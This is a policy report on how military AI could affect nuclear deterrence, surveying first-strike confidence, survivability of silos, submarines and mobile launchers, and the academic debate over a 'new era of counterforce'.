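# Military AI and strategic stability: deterrence, first-strike confidence and resilience

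## Nuclear deterrence, the second strike and strategic stability

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to dissuade an adversary from attacking by making the harm it expects to suffer exceed its expected gain. Between nuclear-armed states, that harm comes from retaliation. A first strike is an opening attack on the other side's nuclear forces, meant to prevent or limit retaliation. A second strike is retaliation with the weapons that survive. A state that can absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return has a second-strike capability, and when both sides have one, strategists call the situation mutual assured destruction. Mutual deterrence can work without trust or goodwill, but it requires each leader to believe that enough of the other side's weapons would survive a surprise attack and that someone would still be able to fire them.

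Artificial intelligence (AI) affects that belief. Software that finds hidden missiles in satellite images, breaks into command networks or guides interceptors could leave the victim of a first strike less able to retaliate. Leaders might also overrate or fear such software long before it works, and either mistake could push them towards striking first.

### Why survivability counts for more than numbers

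The argument over what nuclear weapons are for began with two books published in 1946, which Michael Gerson compares in his chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013). In *The Absolute Weapon*, which he edited, Bernard Brodie concluded from Hiroshima and Nagasaki that the bomb was mainly a threat to cities. Strategists now call attacks on cities and industry countervalue targeting. In *There Will Be No Time*, William Borden expected an attacker to aim first at the enemy's nuclear forces, because cities would be easy to destroy once the enemy's bombers were gone. Attacks on nuclear forces are called counterforce targeting.

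This stemmed from a disagreement about surprise attack. Brodie saw little use in one, because "if retaliation is accepted no victory is worth it". Borden thought that a well-planned surprise attack might prevent the retaliation. Which of them was right depends on whether an attacker can destroy the other side's weapons before they are launched. In the early 1950s bombers were crowded on a few airfields, so Borden's view was plausible. Although the United States had 428 atomic weapons in 1951 and the Soviet Union 25, American officials still worried. NSC-68, the policy paper that shaped much of early US Cold War strategy, warned that two large arsenals might act "not as a deterrent, but as an incitement to war".

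Thomas Schelling, the economist who did much to found the field, recalls in the foreword to the same collection that the point took twelve years to be understood. In 1957 an official US panel, the Gaither Committee, recognised that deterrence required a retaliatory force known to be able to survive an attack meant to destroy it, and that the American force was not assured of surviving one. Albert Wohlstetter's essay "The Delicate Balance of Terror" then supplied the vocabulary. In physics, an equilibrium is stable if it recovers after a disturbance, and Wohlstetter's "delicate" balance was the unstable kind.

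The American remedies depended more on where the weapons were and how fast they could launch than on how many there were. The air force kept some bombers in the air at all times. It retired missiles that took longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive, and put quick-launching, solid-fuelled Minuteman missiles in dispersed, hardened silos. The navy sent Polaris missiles to sea in submarines.

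A state's ability to retaliate depends on how many of its warheads would survive an attack, not just on how many it has. A state with 100 warheads, half of which would survive, can retaliate with fifty, while a state with 1,000, of which 1 per cent would survive, can retaliate with only ten. The state with the smaller arsenal also has much less reason to fire early for fear of losing its weapons. Each side therefore benefits when the other's forces are secure. Schelling describes senators asking Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, why he was pleased that the Soviet Union was making its forces invulnerable. McNamara answered that Soviet leaders would not think of attacking unless they believed their own weapons were vulnerable.

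The number of weapons a state has still matters somewhat. More weapons in more places give an attacker more to destroy. A state that plans counterforce attacks also needs warheads roughly in proportion to its enemy's launchers, while a state that wants only to retaliate against cities does not.

### Land, sea, air and the chain of command

Governments base long-range nuclear weapons on land, in submarines and on aircraft, and each kind of basing has its own weakness. A missile in a silo is ready at short notice and easy to communicate with, but the enemy knows where it is. Its survival depends on the silo's reinforced concrete, or on launching before the enemy's warheads land. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets, made silos more vulnerable because a single attacking missile can threaten up to ten of them. Mobile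 launchers, vehicles that carry and fire a missile, rely on concealment rather than a reinforced silo for protection.

A ballistic-missile submarine on patrol is the hardest target for a surprise attack, and the states that first built such submarines defended them as stabilising for that reason. But the same submarine can also serve a first strike, because a modern missile fired from close to an enemy's coast arrives much sooner than one fired from another continent. Bombers are slow, but crews can take off on warning and a leader can call them back. On the ground, however, bombers are vulnerable. In 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's strategic bombers, and Russia spread much of the fleet across other airbases.

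These weapons cannot deter without nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors and networks that warn of attack and carry orders to the forces. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, radars confirm the missile's track, officers brief a leader, and the leader's order goes out to the crews with codes to prove it is genuine. The US defence department reported in 2025 that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Getting orders to submarines is difficult because a boat deep enough to hide is hard to reach by radio.

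The nine nuclear-armed states combine these elements very differently. The table gives estimates for January 2026 from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces; the rest of each stockpile is in storage.

| State | Stockpile | Deployed | Land-based missiles | Submarines | Aircraft |
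|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324 intercontinental, silo and mobile | 13 | 60 long-range bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 intercontinental, all in silos | 14 | 65 long-range bombers |
| China | 620 | about 34 | 775 launchers, 475 of them intercontinental | 6 | 20 bombers |
| France | 290 | 280 | none | 4 | 50 fighters |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | none | 4 | none |
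| India | 190 | about 12 | 88 launchers | 3 | 48 fighters |
| Pakistan | 170 | none | 126 launchers | none | 36 fighters |
| Israel | 90 | none | 50 launchers | 5, possibly with nuclear cruise missiles | about 50 fighters |
| North Korea | 60 | none | number uncertain | none operational | none known |

Russia and the United States also have shorter-range weapons. Russia has about 1,800 warheads, all thought to be in storage, and the United States has about 200 bombs.

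The United Kingdom relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear deterrent. One is always on patrol with about 40 warheads, and maintenance delays have stretched patrols from 60–70 days in the 1970s to a reported 150–200 days. The United States keeps more than half of its deployed warheads at sea, with silos and bombers as insurance. Pakistan and North Korea have no operational missile submarines, so their second-strike capability depends on the weapons they can hide or protect on land. China long kept nearly all its warheads separate from its missiles but is moving away from that practice. Kristensen and Korda think it may now have a small number with its operational forces, though they call this estimate very uncertain.

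### Strategic stability, narrow and broad

In this report, strategic stability means a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first. The term can also mean, more broadly, the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers or, most broadly, any international situation that makes war unlikely. Gerson notes that it has never had an agreed definition or measure.

Governments switch between these meanings. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the American and Chinese accounts both used the phrase "constructive" strategic stability, but the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, found that the two governments meant different things by it. The White House applied the phrase to understandings on Iran and North Korea and to a package that included aircraft orders and a Board of Trade, none of which shows whether a missile would survive an attack.

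Strategic stability in the narrow sense includes crisis stability, the absence of pressure to strike first during a confrontation, and arms-race stability, the absence of pressure to build more or different weapons in peacetime. A crisis is unstable when each side fears that the other is about to fire and that it will lose its weapons if it waits. The same fear of being disarmed can create both kinds of pressure, over minutes in a crisis and over years in a weapons programme.

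A weapon can improve crisis stability while harming arms-race stability, as China's new missile silos probably do. Kristensen and Korda count about 320 silo launchers for China's DF-31B missile, and do not think that China has put multiple warheads on the missiles in its new silo fields. An attacker would therefore have to use at least one warhead on each silo to destroy at most one, and perhaps none, since many of the silos may be empty. That makes a disarming strike less attractive and gives a Chinese leader less reason to fire in haste. But American planners see the same silos as several hundred new targets and possibly several hundred new missiles, which gives them an argument for deploying more warheads.

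China also appears to be preparing to launch on warning, which means retaliating on sensor evidence before any warhead has landed. If the silos come to depend on this, they will improve crisis stability less, because leaders will have little time to decide and could respond to a false alarm.

Some strategists have doubted that more stability is always better. Schelling mentions the Cold War worry that a perfectly stable nuclear balance might free the Soviet Union to invade Western Europe without fear of an American nuclear response. This is a fair objection to the narrow definition of stability, which excludes conventional war, but it is not a reason to want forces that an enemy could destroy on the ground.

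### Defeating a second strike

An attacker can defeat a second strike by destroying the weapons before launch, by stopping the order to launch, or by intercepting the missiles in flight. AI could be used for each of these.

An attacker must find a mobile launcher or a submarine before destroying it. Machine-learning systems could search satellite images, radar returns and underwater sound far faster than human analysts, and pass a location to a weapon before the target moves. AI could also help an attacker prevent a launch order from being given or received, by finding flaws in the software of warning and communication networks or feeding them false data. It could help missile defences track incoming objects, tell warheads from decoys and assign interceptors, and perhaps make the interceptors cheaper to design and build. A state with a long lead in AI-driven weapons research might improve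 all of these capabilities at once.

The methods also reinforce one another. Suppose a state has 400 warheads, a first strike destroys 95 per cent of them, and the attacker's missile defence stops 80 per cent of those launched in retaliation. Twenty warheads survive the strike and four get through. If the state had launched all 400 first, the same defence would have let 80 through, and in practice more, because so many missiles would exhaust the interceptors. Missile defence is therefore most useful to the side that strikes first. Schelling credits McNamara with persuading Soviet leaders of this, and it became the reasoning behind the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The United States left the treaty in 2002. Even in this example, the four warheads that get through could destroy four cities, so an attacker would have to be extremely sure that every step would work.

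As far as outsiders can tell, AI plays a modest role in nuclear forces today. Kristensen and Korda report that it now contributes to many NC3 systems, and that analysts assume it is used mainly for maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, with launch authority, targeting and crisis advice left to people. Secrecy makes this assumption hard to check. The assumption also covers only states' use of AI in their own command systems, not the tools an adversary might use to find submarines or enter networks.

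### The setting in 2026

New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The two countries now have no bilateral limit on such weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, 2026). Donald Trump had rejected a Russian call to extend the treaty for a year and asked for a new one that included China (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Some American politicians argued that the old limits would have hindered a response to China's build-up (Gulf Today, 2026). In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders declared that nuclear war must never be fought, but announced no arms-control talks.

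China is now counted as a third large nuclear power, though its 620 warheads are still a fraction of the American or Russian stockpile. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. How much this should change American plans depends on the long-standing choice between targeting cities and targeting silos. The United States would need a larger force to destroy a second adversary's silos, but not if its force is meant to survive an attack and retaliate against cities.

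The world has about 12,187 nuclear warheads, far fewer than the 1986 peak of about 70,300 given in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired weapons. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), the number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running and is now about 9,745. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals, and France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its stockpile and stop disclosing the size.

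The large nuclear modernisation programmes are late. The American Sentinel missile is at least four years behind schedule and about 81 per cent over its projected cost, so the Minuteman III it was to replace will stay in its silos until at least 2050. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule and has failed more test launches than it has passed. Much of the nuclear forces that AI-assisted sensors and cyberattacks would have to defeat over the next two decades is therefore already in service.

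New START also required the two sides to tell each other what they had deployed. They stopped exchanging that data in 2023, and with the treaty gone, neither has to resume. Each must now judge the other's forces from its own intelligence.

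## First-strike confidence: what an attacker would have to believe

First-strike confidence is how sure a leader is that a disarming strike, one that destroys the victim's second-strike capability, would succeed. First-strike capability is whether the strike would actually succeed. A state might be able to destroy all of a rival's launchers without knowing it, because nobody can check the list of targets. It might also be sure that a strike would succeed when it would fail.

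The state that fears an attack may judge the danger differently from the attacker. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if AI mainly helps a state process intelligence it already collects, its rivals may not notice the improvement. The attacker's confidence could then rise while the victim felt as safe as before. The victim could also become more fearful while the attacker's confidence stayed the same. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, thought AI was more likely to make attacks on nuclear forces seem more effective than to make them so. That impression matters because, as Horowitz (2026) suggests, states that doubt their own second strike are more likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways.

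### The arithmetic of complete success

Suppose a state hides 100 mobile launchers and 12 submarines, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, so a miss against one target does not change the chance of a miss against another. The chance of destroying all 112 is 0.99 to the power of 112, or about 32 per cent. There is a 37 per cent chance that exactly one target survives and a 31 per cent chance that two or more do.

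To have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding against every target, the attacker needs about a 99.95 per cent chance against each one. With a 90 per cent chance against each, which would be a remarkable achievement against submarines, the attacker would succeed against all of them about once in 130,000 attempts.

Each per-target figure is the product of the probabilities of success at four steps. The attacker has to detect the launcher, tell it from a decoy, and know where it will be when the warhead arrives, and the warhead has to work. If the four steps are equally reliable, each must succeed about 99.99 per cent of the time for the per-target figure to reach 99.95 per cent.

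More warheads can make up for some failures. Chrzanowski (1991), in *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability*, used 80 per cent as an illustrative reliability for a nuclear weapon. At that reliability, five weapons aimed at one target give a 99.97 per cent chance that at least one works, but the attacker then needs 560 weapons for the 112 targets. Extra warheads make up only for faults in the weapons, and do not help if the target is not where they are aimed.

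The arithmetic also rests on the disputed assumption that a single survivor means failure. According to Winter-Levy, the dominant view among academics is that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons gains the United States little, because the other 10 per cent would still devastate it. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. In the example, an attacker willing to accept up to two survivors has about a 90 per cent chance of a tolerable result, although one of those survivors might be a submarine with dozens of warheads.

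### Errors that spare many weapons at once

Independence is the most doubtful assumption in the example. An attacker would probably look for all the launchers with one detection model, or with several trained on much the same intelligence. If the victim parks some launchers under a new kind of netting that hides the feature the software relies on, the software will miss all of them.

If there is a 5 per cent chance of such a flaw, the flaw would spare 22 of the 112 targets, and everything else works perfectly, the average chance of destroying any given target is still about 99 per cent. But the chance of destroying them all is 95 per cent, compared with 32 per cent if errors were independent, because the misses occur together. When the strike fails, 22 targets survive, which would practically never happen with independent errors.

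For the same average performance, a shared error makes complete success more likely and failure much worse, so it does not necessarily make a disarming strike less attractive. The attacker's main difficulty is measuring the risk. Random misses show up in tests. To be 95 per cent sure that the failure rate is below 0.05 per cent, an attacker needs about 6,000 realistic trials without a miss, which is hard, but planners know what they have to do. A flaw that the tests share with the model will not show up however many trials they run. If nobody has photographed the new netting, it is not in the test set, so the 5 per cent in the example is a guess.

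The victim can also cause such flaws in the attacker's AI on purpose. As Horowitz and colleagues explain, an adversary can craft inputs that make a neural network misidentify an object with high confidence, or can corrupt the network's training data. In 2019 they knew of only partial remedies for crafted inputs. An operator who relied on the software's own confidence score would see nothing wrong.

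A second kind of sensor helps if its mistakes have different causes from the first's. Radar may pick up a vehicle that netting hides from a camera. Adding radar helps much less if analysts trained both systems on the same list of supposed launcher sites.

Defenders can suffer shared failures too. Chrzanowski thought it possible but unlikely that a Soviet breakthrough in anti-submarine warfare or a fleet-wide technical fault would make all the American missile submarines ineffective. Either would help an attacker far more than slightly better odds against each boat.

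### What the prize would have to be worth

A leader who has estimated the probability of success still has to decide whether it is high enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple threshold. The paper is about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the cognitive work people do), and Tan uses a nuclear standoff as a contrast.

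Let V be the value of the prize if a first strike succeeds, π the chance of success, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of mounting the attack. The expected gain from striking is πV − (1 − π)D − I. Tan assumes that a state which waits survives and neither gains nor loses, so a strike pays only if this expression is above zero. That means:

V > [I + (1 − π)D] / π

The table sets D at 100 and I at 1.

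| Chance of success (π) | Value the prize must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 910 |
| 32% | 216 |
| 50% | 102 |
| 90% | 12.2 |
| 95% | 6.3 |
| 99% | 2.0 |
| 99.9% | 1.1 |

At a 32 per cent chance of success, the figure from the multiplication example, disarming the rival would have to be worth more than twice the damage from retaliation. At 99 per cent, it would have to be worth only a fiftieth of that damage. Small gains matter a great deal when the chance of success is already high, because moving from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the required value to a sixth.

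By this reasoning, a leader does not need to be certain of success. The confidence required depends on how bad retaliation looks compared with the value of victory. If a leader values victory at a thousandth of the loss of the country's main cities, the chance of success must be about 99.9 per cent, even if the attack brings no other losses. If the leader values it at a tenth of that loss, about 91 per cent is enough.

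Tan's threshold assumes that every failed strike leads to the same level of damage, although missing 22 launchers would have very different results from missing one. It also sets the value of waiting at zero, which is reasonable in peacetime but much less so in a crisis.

### The cost of waiting

Glenn Kent, a US Air Force general who later worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, objected to the same assumption in Cold War planning. His memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), describes how analysts compared the Soviet Union's loss from striking first with its loss under the status quo, which they took to be zero. Kent thought that in a crisis Soviet leaders might instead compare going first with going second, and that American leaders might do the same. The expected loss from waiting was then the loss from going second multiplied by the probability that the other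 side would strike first.

To measure this, Kent needed a definition of cost. For each side he used:

cost = damage to self + λ × (1 − damage to enemy)

The cost of a nuclear war to a side is the damage it suffers plus λ times the damage it fails to inflict. Damage is the share of what a side values that is destroyed. This includes its population, war industry and leadership. Kent set λ at 0.3 because leaders care more about protecting their own country than about hurting the other. If each side loses 70 per cent of what it values, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79. The cost is never below zero, so by this measure neither side gains from a nuclear war.

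Kent and his assistants built an index of first-strike stability on these costs. Canavan (1997), in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, a technical note from Los Alamos National Laboratory, uses the same kind of weighted cost and takes a ratio:

index = cost of striking first / cost of striking second

An index near 1 means that a side fares about as badly whether it strikes first or second, so it has little to gain by hurrying. The lower the index, the worse it is to strike second rather than first.

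In Canavan's main case, each side has 1,000 missiles with three warheads each, and each warhead has a 60 per cent chance of destroying the missile it attacks. The attacker best limits its own losses by sending about 70 per cent of its warheads, or 2,100, against the enemy's missiles. Canavan's equations give about 146 surviving missiles with 438 warheads, while the attacker has 900 warheads left for other targets. The index is about 0.6. If each missile carries only one warhead, the index is close to 1, because the attacker must use at least one warhead to destroy each enemy warhead.

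Better targeting lowers the index long before it makes a disarming strike possible. For the three-warhead forces, the index falls from about 1 when each warhead has a 40 per cent chance of destroying its target to about 0.25 when that chance is high. AI that improved those chances would give both sides more reason to strike first, even if neither expected a perfect strike.

In the best-known finding from this work, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) concluded in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* that the types of nuclear weapons and the way each side based them affected stability more than total numbers did. They saw no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of the time. But they thought merely cutting numbers might make a first strike more tempting, so they wanted any cuts to come with better basing. For instance, a treaty that removed submarines and left missiles in silos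 would shrink both arsenals but make each easier to destroy.

This follows partly from the order in which an attacker would choose targets. Kent's RAND memoir describes curves that start with submarines in port, where each warhead achieves the most, followed by bombers on the ground and missiles in silos. Submarine patrol areas and the airspace into which bombers have escaped come last, and the returns there are so poor that the attacker may do better to stop. AI-assisted search could matter most for these last targets, by letting the attacker strike a known position instead of barraging a wide area.

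These calculations have narrow uses. Chrzanowski, whose laboratory ran similar ones, thought their detailed results less important than the lesson, which he called self-evident, that forces need survivable basing. Kent left out stress, bad information and misread intentions because he did not think anyone could quantify them. His work also dealt with only two powers. *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* extends the analysis to all the major nuclear states and their possible coalitions. An American president considering a strike on China, for example, would have to hold back enough weapons to deter Russia.

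### The argument that AI could tempt an attacker

Some writers think that AI could give a state enough confidence to strike. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. They argue that the prospect of a rival developing superintelligent AI, far more capable than people, could create windows of opportunity for a disarming strike. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, makes a more technical case. The full argument needs five premises:

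1. AI will let a state find almost all of a rival's hidden weapons at the same time.
2. The state will be able to destroy them, and to block or intercept whatever is left.
3. The rival will not adapt in time.
4. The state's leader will believe all this firmly enough to act on it.
5. The leader will judge that the prize, or the danger of waiting, justifies the remaining risk.

Winter-Levy expects finding submarines to remain a matter of probabilities because the search problem is so hard. But the strike need not be perfect if missile defences can stop what it misses, and pimpale says that missile defence is what makes the scheme workable. In the example with 112 targets, if each survivor fires one single-warhead missile and defences stop 80 per cent of them, the chance that nothing gets through rises from 32 to about 80 per cent. This is one reason Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike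 Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that competitive nationwide missile defences generally erode first-strike stability.

According to Winter-Levy, whether the rival adapts in time depends on how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast threatened states respond. If the advantage comes first, the rival is vulnerable until it adapts. He thinks a very rapid advance in AI would make such periods more dangerous, and that slow bureaucracies could create them even if AI advances more slowly.

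The argument depends on both surprise and scale, which conflict. The improvements most likely to surprise a rival are in software that analyses existing intelligence, but Pimpale's scheme also needs thousands of cheap ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 more in space. Rivals would see these being deployed and would have years to respond, often with measures as cheap as decoys. A window for a first strike is therefore most plausible against a rival with few, poorly concealed weapons, where better software alone would make a strike possible.

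### Whether a president would believe the system

Lalwani asks what would happen if someone told the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might doubt the system, or might accept the claim but still not be sure enough of it to attack.

An attacker would have good reasons to doubt that its system had found every weapon. Nobody outside China knows for sure how many there are. The system could correctly identify 112 launchers and still miss three. The expected total would come from intelligence estimates, which might rest on the same images that the system had searched. Lalwani adds that to be certain of every location, an attacker must also be certain that the system has defeated every countermeasure.

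The attacker also could not rehearse the whole operation. It could test many of the parts separately by hunting for its own hidden launchers, shadowing a submarine, or comparing some of the system's reports with a spy's. Testing malware on the real command network might look like the start of an attack, so planners would have to use a model of the network, and secrecy would limit the model's accuracy. Success in separate tests would not show that all the parts would work at the same moment against an enemy who was reacting.

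Leaders may be harder to persuade than their planners. Davis (1989) observes in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* that technical military calculations seldom overawe political leaders, who often seek a range of advice and care enormously about avoiding the destruction of even a small part of their country. Winter-Levy also expects institutions to cause delay, because armed forces take much longer to test a new capability and rewrite their doctrine than engineers take to make a breakthrough.

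He also points to the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons and did not use them against the Soviet Union. American leaders thought the public would not tolerate such an attack, and they did not want to start another war. That history shows an advantage does not always lead to an attack, but it is weaker evidence about a future crisis, because the Americans of the late 1940s had no Soviet nuclear strike to fear.

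Horowitz and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency of people to surrender their judgement to a machine, which suggests another, less comforting answer to Lalwani's question. Suppose a targeting system had correctly located thousands of vehicles in a conventional war. Officers who had relied on it for months might pass on its list of nuclear launchers with few caveats, although finding most of an army's trucks is little evidence that it has found all of a country's missiles. A sceptical president could then hear the same confident answer from several advisers who had all got it from one system.

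### Deception and the fog of war

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, challenges the idea that AI will make war more transparent. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), he argues that AI could have a huge effect on strategic stability even if retaliatory forces remain safe. According to Karadeniz's (2025) review of the book, Geist thinks total awareness is unreachable because of the basic problem of reasoning under uncertainty. Lin (2025) makes the point in the title of another review, *More Data Is Not the Answer*. According to Winter-Levy, Geist has also argued that some of the search problems might be computationally intractable even for extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far himself.

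Geist's "fog-of-war machines" are deception systems that combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and tricks against radar. A state could park a decoy vehicle in a forest, broadcast a missile unit's radio traffic from the same place and circulate forged photographs of a convoy on its way there. An attacker normally guards against error by checking one source against another, but here the sources would agree and make the attacker more confident of the wrong location.

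The hider also has the easier task, because it needs to keep only a few real weapons in doubt. An attacker can use AI to detect fakes and may expose many of them, but for a disarming strike it has to be right about nearly every real weapon.

Deception can protect weapons without deterring an attack. An attacker that mistakes decoys for launchers, and does not suspect deception, is just as confident as one that has found the real launchers. It may strike, and then suffer retaliation from the weapons it missed. To deter an attack, a state has to let its rivals know that it is good at deception without revealing its methods.

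### Worse odds when a leader expects an attack

Most of these reasons for caution assume that waiting is fairly safe, and a leader in a crisis may not think so. Kent's cost of waiting can be added to Tan's threshold. Let q be the chance that the enemy will strike if the leader waits, and W the damage from absorbing that strike. Attacking first is then the better choice if:

V > [I + (1 − π)D − qW] / π

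Suppose D and W are 100, I is 1, and a first strike has an even chance of success. If the leader sees no danger of attack, the prize must exceed 102 to justify striking. That threshold falls to 52 if the leader puts the danger at 25 per cent, and to 2 at 50 per cent. Above 51 per cent it is negative, so the leader does better to strike even if victory is worth nothing.

Davis thought that desperation and fatalism were more likely than calculation to lead to a first strike. A leader might conclude that total war was inevitable, that the enemy was almost certain to strike first, or that attacking was the only chance of survival, however small. Drawing on cognitive science and on cases such as Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor, Davis also argued that people under pressure may ignore unlikely outcomes, exaggerate the merits of the option they already favour and, when desperate, give too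 much weight to the best case. Few leaders in peacetime would attack because an AI system gave them a 60 per cent chance of disarming the enemy, but a leader who expected to lose the country within the hour might.

Striking first can look like the better choice even when the odds of a completely successful strike are close to zero. Suppose a first strike could not disarm the enemy but would reduce the leader's losses from 100 to 60, and that attacking adds a further loss of 1. Striking then means a total loss of 61, so it becomes the better choice once the leader thinks an enemy attack is more than 61 per cent likely. AI could therefore be dangerous in a crisis even if it only made limiting the damage look achievable.

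But if a first strike would barely reduce the damage, waiting is still better at almost any level of fear, because striking guarantees a disaster that might not otherwise happen. Davis wanted leaders to hear constantly that no first strike could save their country, so that going second would not seem much worse than going first. That advice would stop working if AI made it possible for a first strike to greatly reduce the damage, or if leaders came to believe that it had.

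## Concealment and hardening on land: mobile launchers and silos

The odds that a disarming strike succeeds depend on the chance of destroying each weapon. On land, a state can keep that chance low through hardening or concealment. Silos rely on hardening, with so much concrete and steel around the missile that only a very close explosion will destroy it. A nuclear explosion nearly three kilometres away can wreck a mobile launcher in the field, so these launchers rely on concealment, which keeps the attacker from knowing where they are.

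AI could greatly improve the search for mobile launchers, which depend on concealment to survive. It has so far contributed little to the gains in missile accuracy that make hardened silos vulnerable.

### How accurate missiles defeat silos

Whether a warhead destroys a silo depends mainly on two distances. The lethal radius (LR) is how close the warhead has to explode. The circular error probable (CEP) is the median miss distance, so half of all warheads land closer to the target than this and half land farther away. If the misses scatter evenly around the silo, the standard estimate for one working warhead is:

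kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

When a warhead's lethal radius (LR) equals its median miss distance (CEP), it has a 50 per cent chance of destroying a silo. If engineers halve the miss distance, LR/CEP becomes 2, its square is 4, and the probability rises to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent.

Improving a warhead's accuracy is a more effective way to destroy hardened targets than increasing its explosive yield. The lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield, so doubling it takes eight times the yield. An attacker that halves its miss distance can therefore do the same damage with a warhead an eighth as powerful. The political scientist Daryl Press applies this to American ballistic missiles in a chapter for a Japanese defence institute, *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023). Their miss distance has roughly halved twice since 1985,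 so a warhead with about one sixty-fourth of the old yield could now do the same damage. Smaller warheads that explode in the air would also cause much less fallout. Press expects conventional weapons to become accurate enough to destroy more hardened targets too, which he thinks might make leaders less reluctant to attempt a disarming strike.

The best American missile had a CEP of 183 metres in the mid-1980s. By 2010 the figure was 90 to 120 metres, and new fuzes that adjust the height of the explosion have since improved results about as much as cutting the CEP to 60 metres would. Press estimates that two Minuteman III warheads had a 79 per cent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have a 96 per cent chance today, even without the new fuzes. A 79 per cent chance with a CEP of 183 metres implies a lethal radius of about 194 metres. With that radius and a CEP of 120 metres, the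 formula gives two warheads a 97 per cent chance, close to Press's estimate.

When warheads are this accurate, the main risk to the attacker is that a missile breaks down. Planners used to assign at most two warheads to a silo, because the first explosion could destroy or deflect the warheads behind it, a problem known as fratricide. Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88* that accuracy largely removes this problem. A warhead that arrives will almost certainly destroy the silo, so losing the ones behind it does not matter, and a warhead that fails on the way does not explode near the others. The attacker can therefore send a third or fourth warhead to make up for breakdowns.

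A silo's main value today is that it uses up the attacker's warheads. If each warhead works 80 per cent of the time and never misses, three warheads have a 99.2 per cent chance of destroying a silo. Firing three at each of the 320 or so new silos that China has built would take 960 warheads, more than half of those the United States has deployed, and two or three silos would probably survive.

The formula assumes that the misses centre on the target, but a guidance error common to all the missiles would push every warhead off in the same direction. Nobody has fired hundreds of missiles along their wartime routes to check for such an error.

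The improvements in accuracy came from better gyroscopes, accelerometers and fuzes, and from matching the view below to stored images. Machine learning can help more with determining whether a given silo contains a missile.

### The "new era of counterforce" and its critics

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017), Press and Keir Lieber, of Georgetown University, made the best-known case that both kinds of protection are wearing away. They modelled strikes on hardened targets with American weapons of 1985 and of 2017. According to their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017. They concluded that a plausible strike could eliminate as many as 200 silos.

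Lieber and Press's argument about concealment rests more on trends. Drones, ground sensors and radar satellites now supplement the older cameras and listening posts. They collect more kinds of signal, observe for longer and send their data to commanders faster. Lieber and Press also modelled how much of North Korea's road network such sensors could cover, and found its mobile missiles highly exposed. But as Ludvik points out, they concede in a footnote that the result does not apply to countries as big as Russia or China.

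They concluded from this that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid further cuts to its arsenal. In the Cold War, equal cuts could make both sides safer, because they removed the attacker's warheads along with the victim's silos. A treaty that limits only nuclear weapons still removes targets but leaves in place the conventional missiles, sensors and missile defences that help to attack the remaining ones.

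This is a good argument against very small arsenals but a weaker one for better counterforce weapons. Lieber and Press accept that such weapons could set off arms races and lead rivals to deploy their forces in dangerous ways. They reply that the United States will build the same sensors and precision weapons for conventional war anyway, so holding back would gain it little. The physicist Frank von Hippel objected to both the policy and the publicity around it. He warned in *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"* (2017) that talk of a successful American first strike feeds worst-case thinking in Moscow and Beijing, and could make a false alarm from Russia's early-warning system more believable.

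In their reply, *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Snyder and Pelopidas argue that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid reason to consider American submarines vulnerable. The reply does not rebut the case that silos are vulnerable. MIT researchers Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald raised a wider objection in 2018, in letters to *Physics and Society* alongside Saperstein's. They accepted the claim about accuracy but thought it mattered little, because only the United States and Russia kept many weapons in silos. They thought the claim about sensors was much weaker, because Lieber and Press listed improvements for the searchers but ignored how the hiders would respond.

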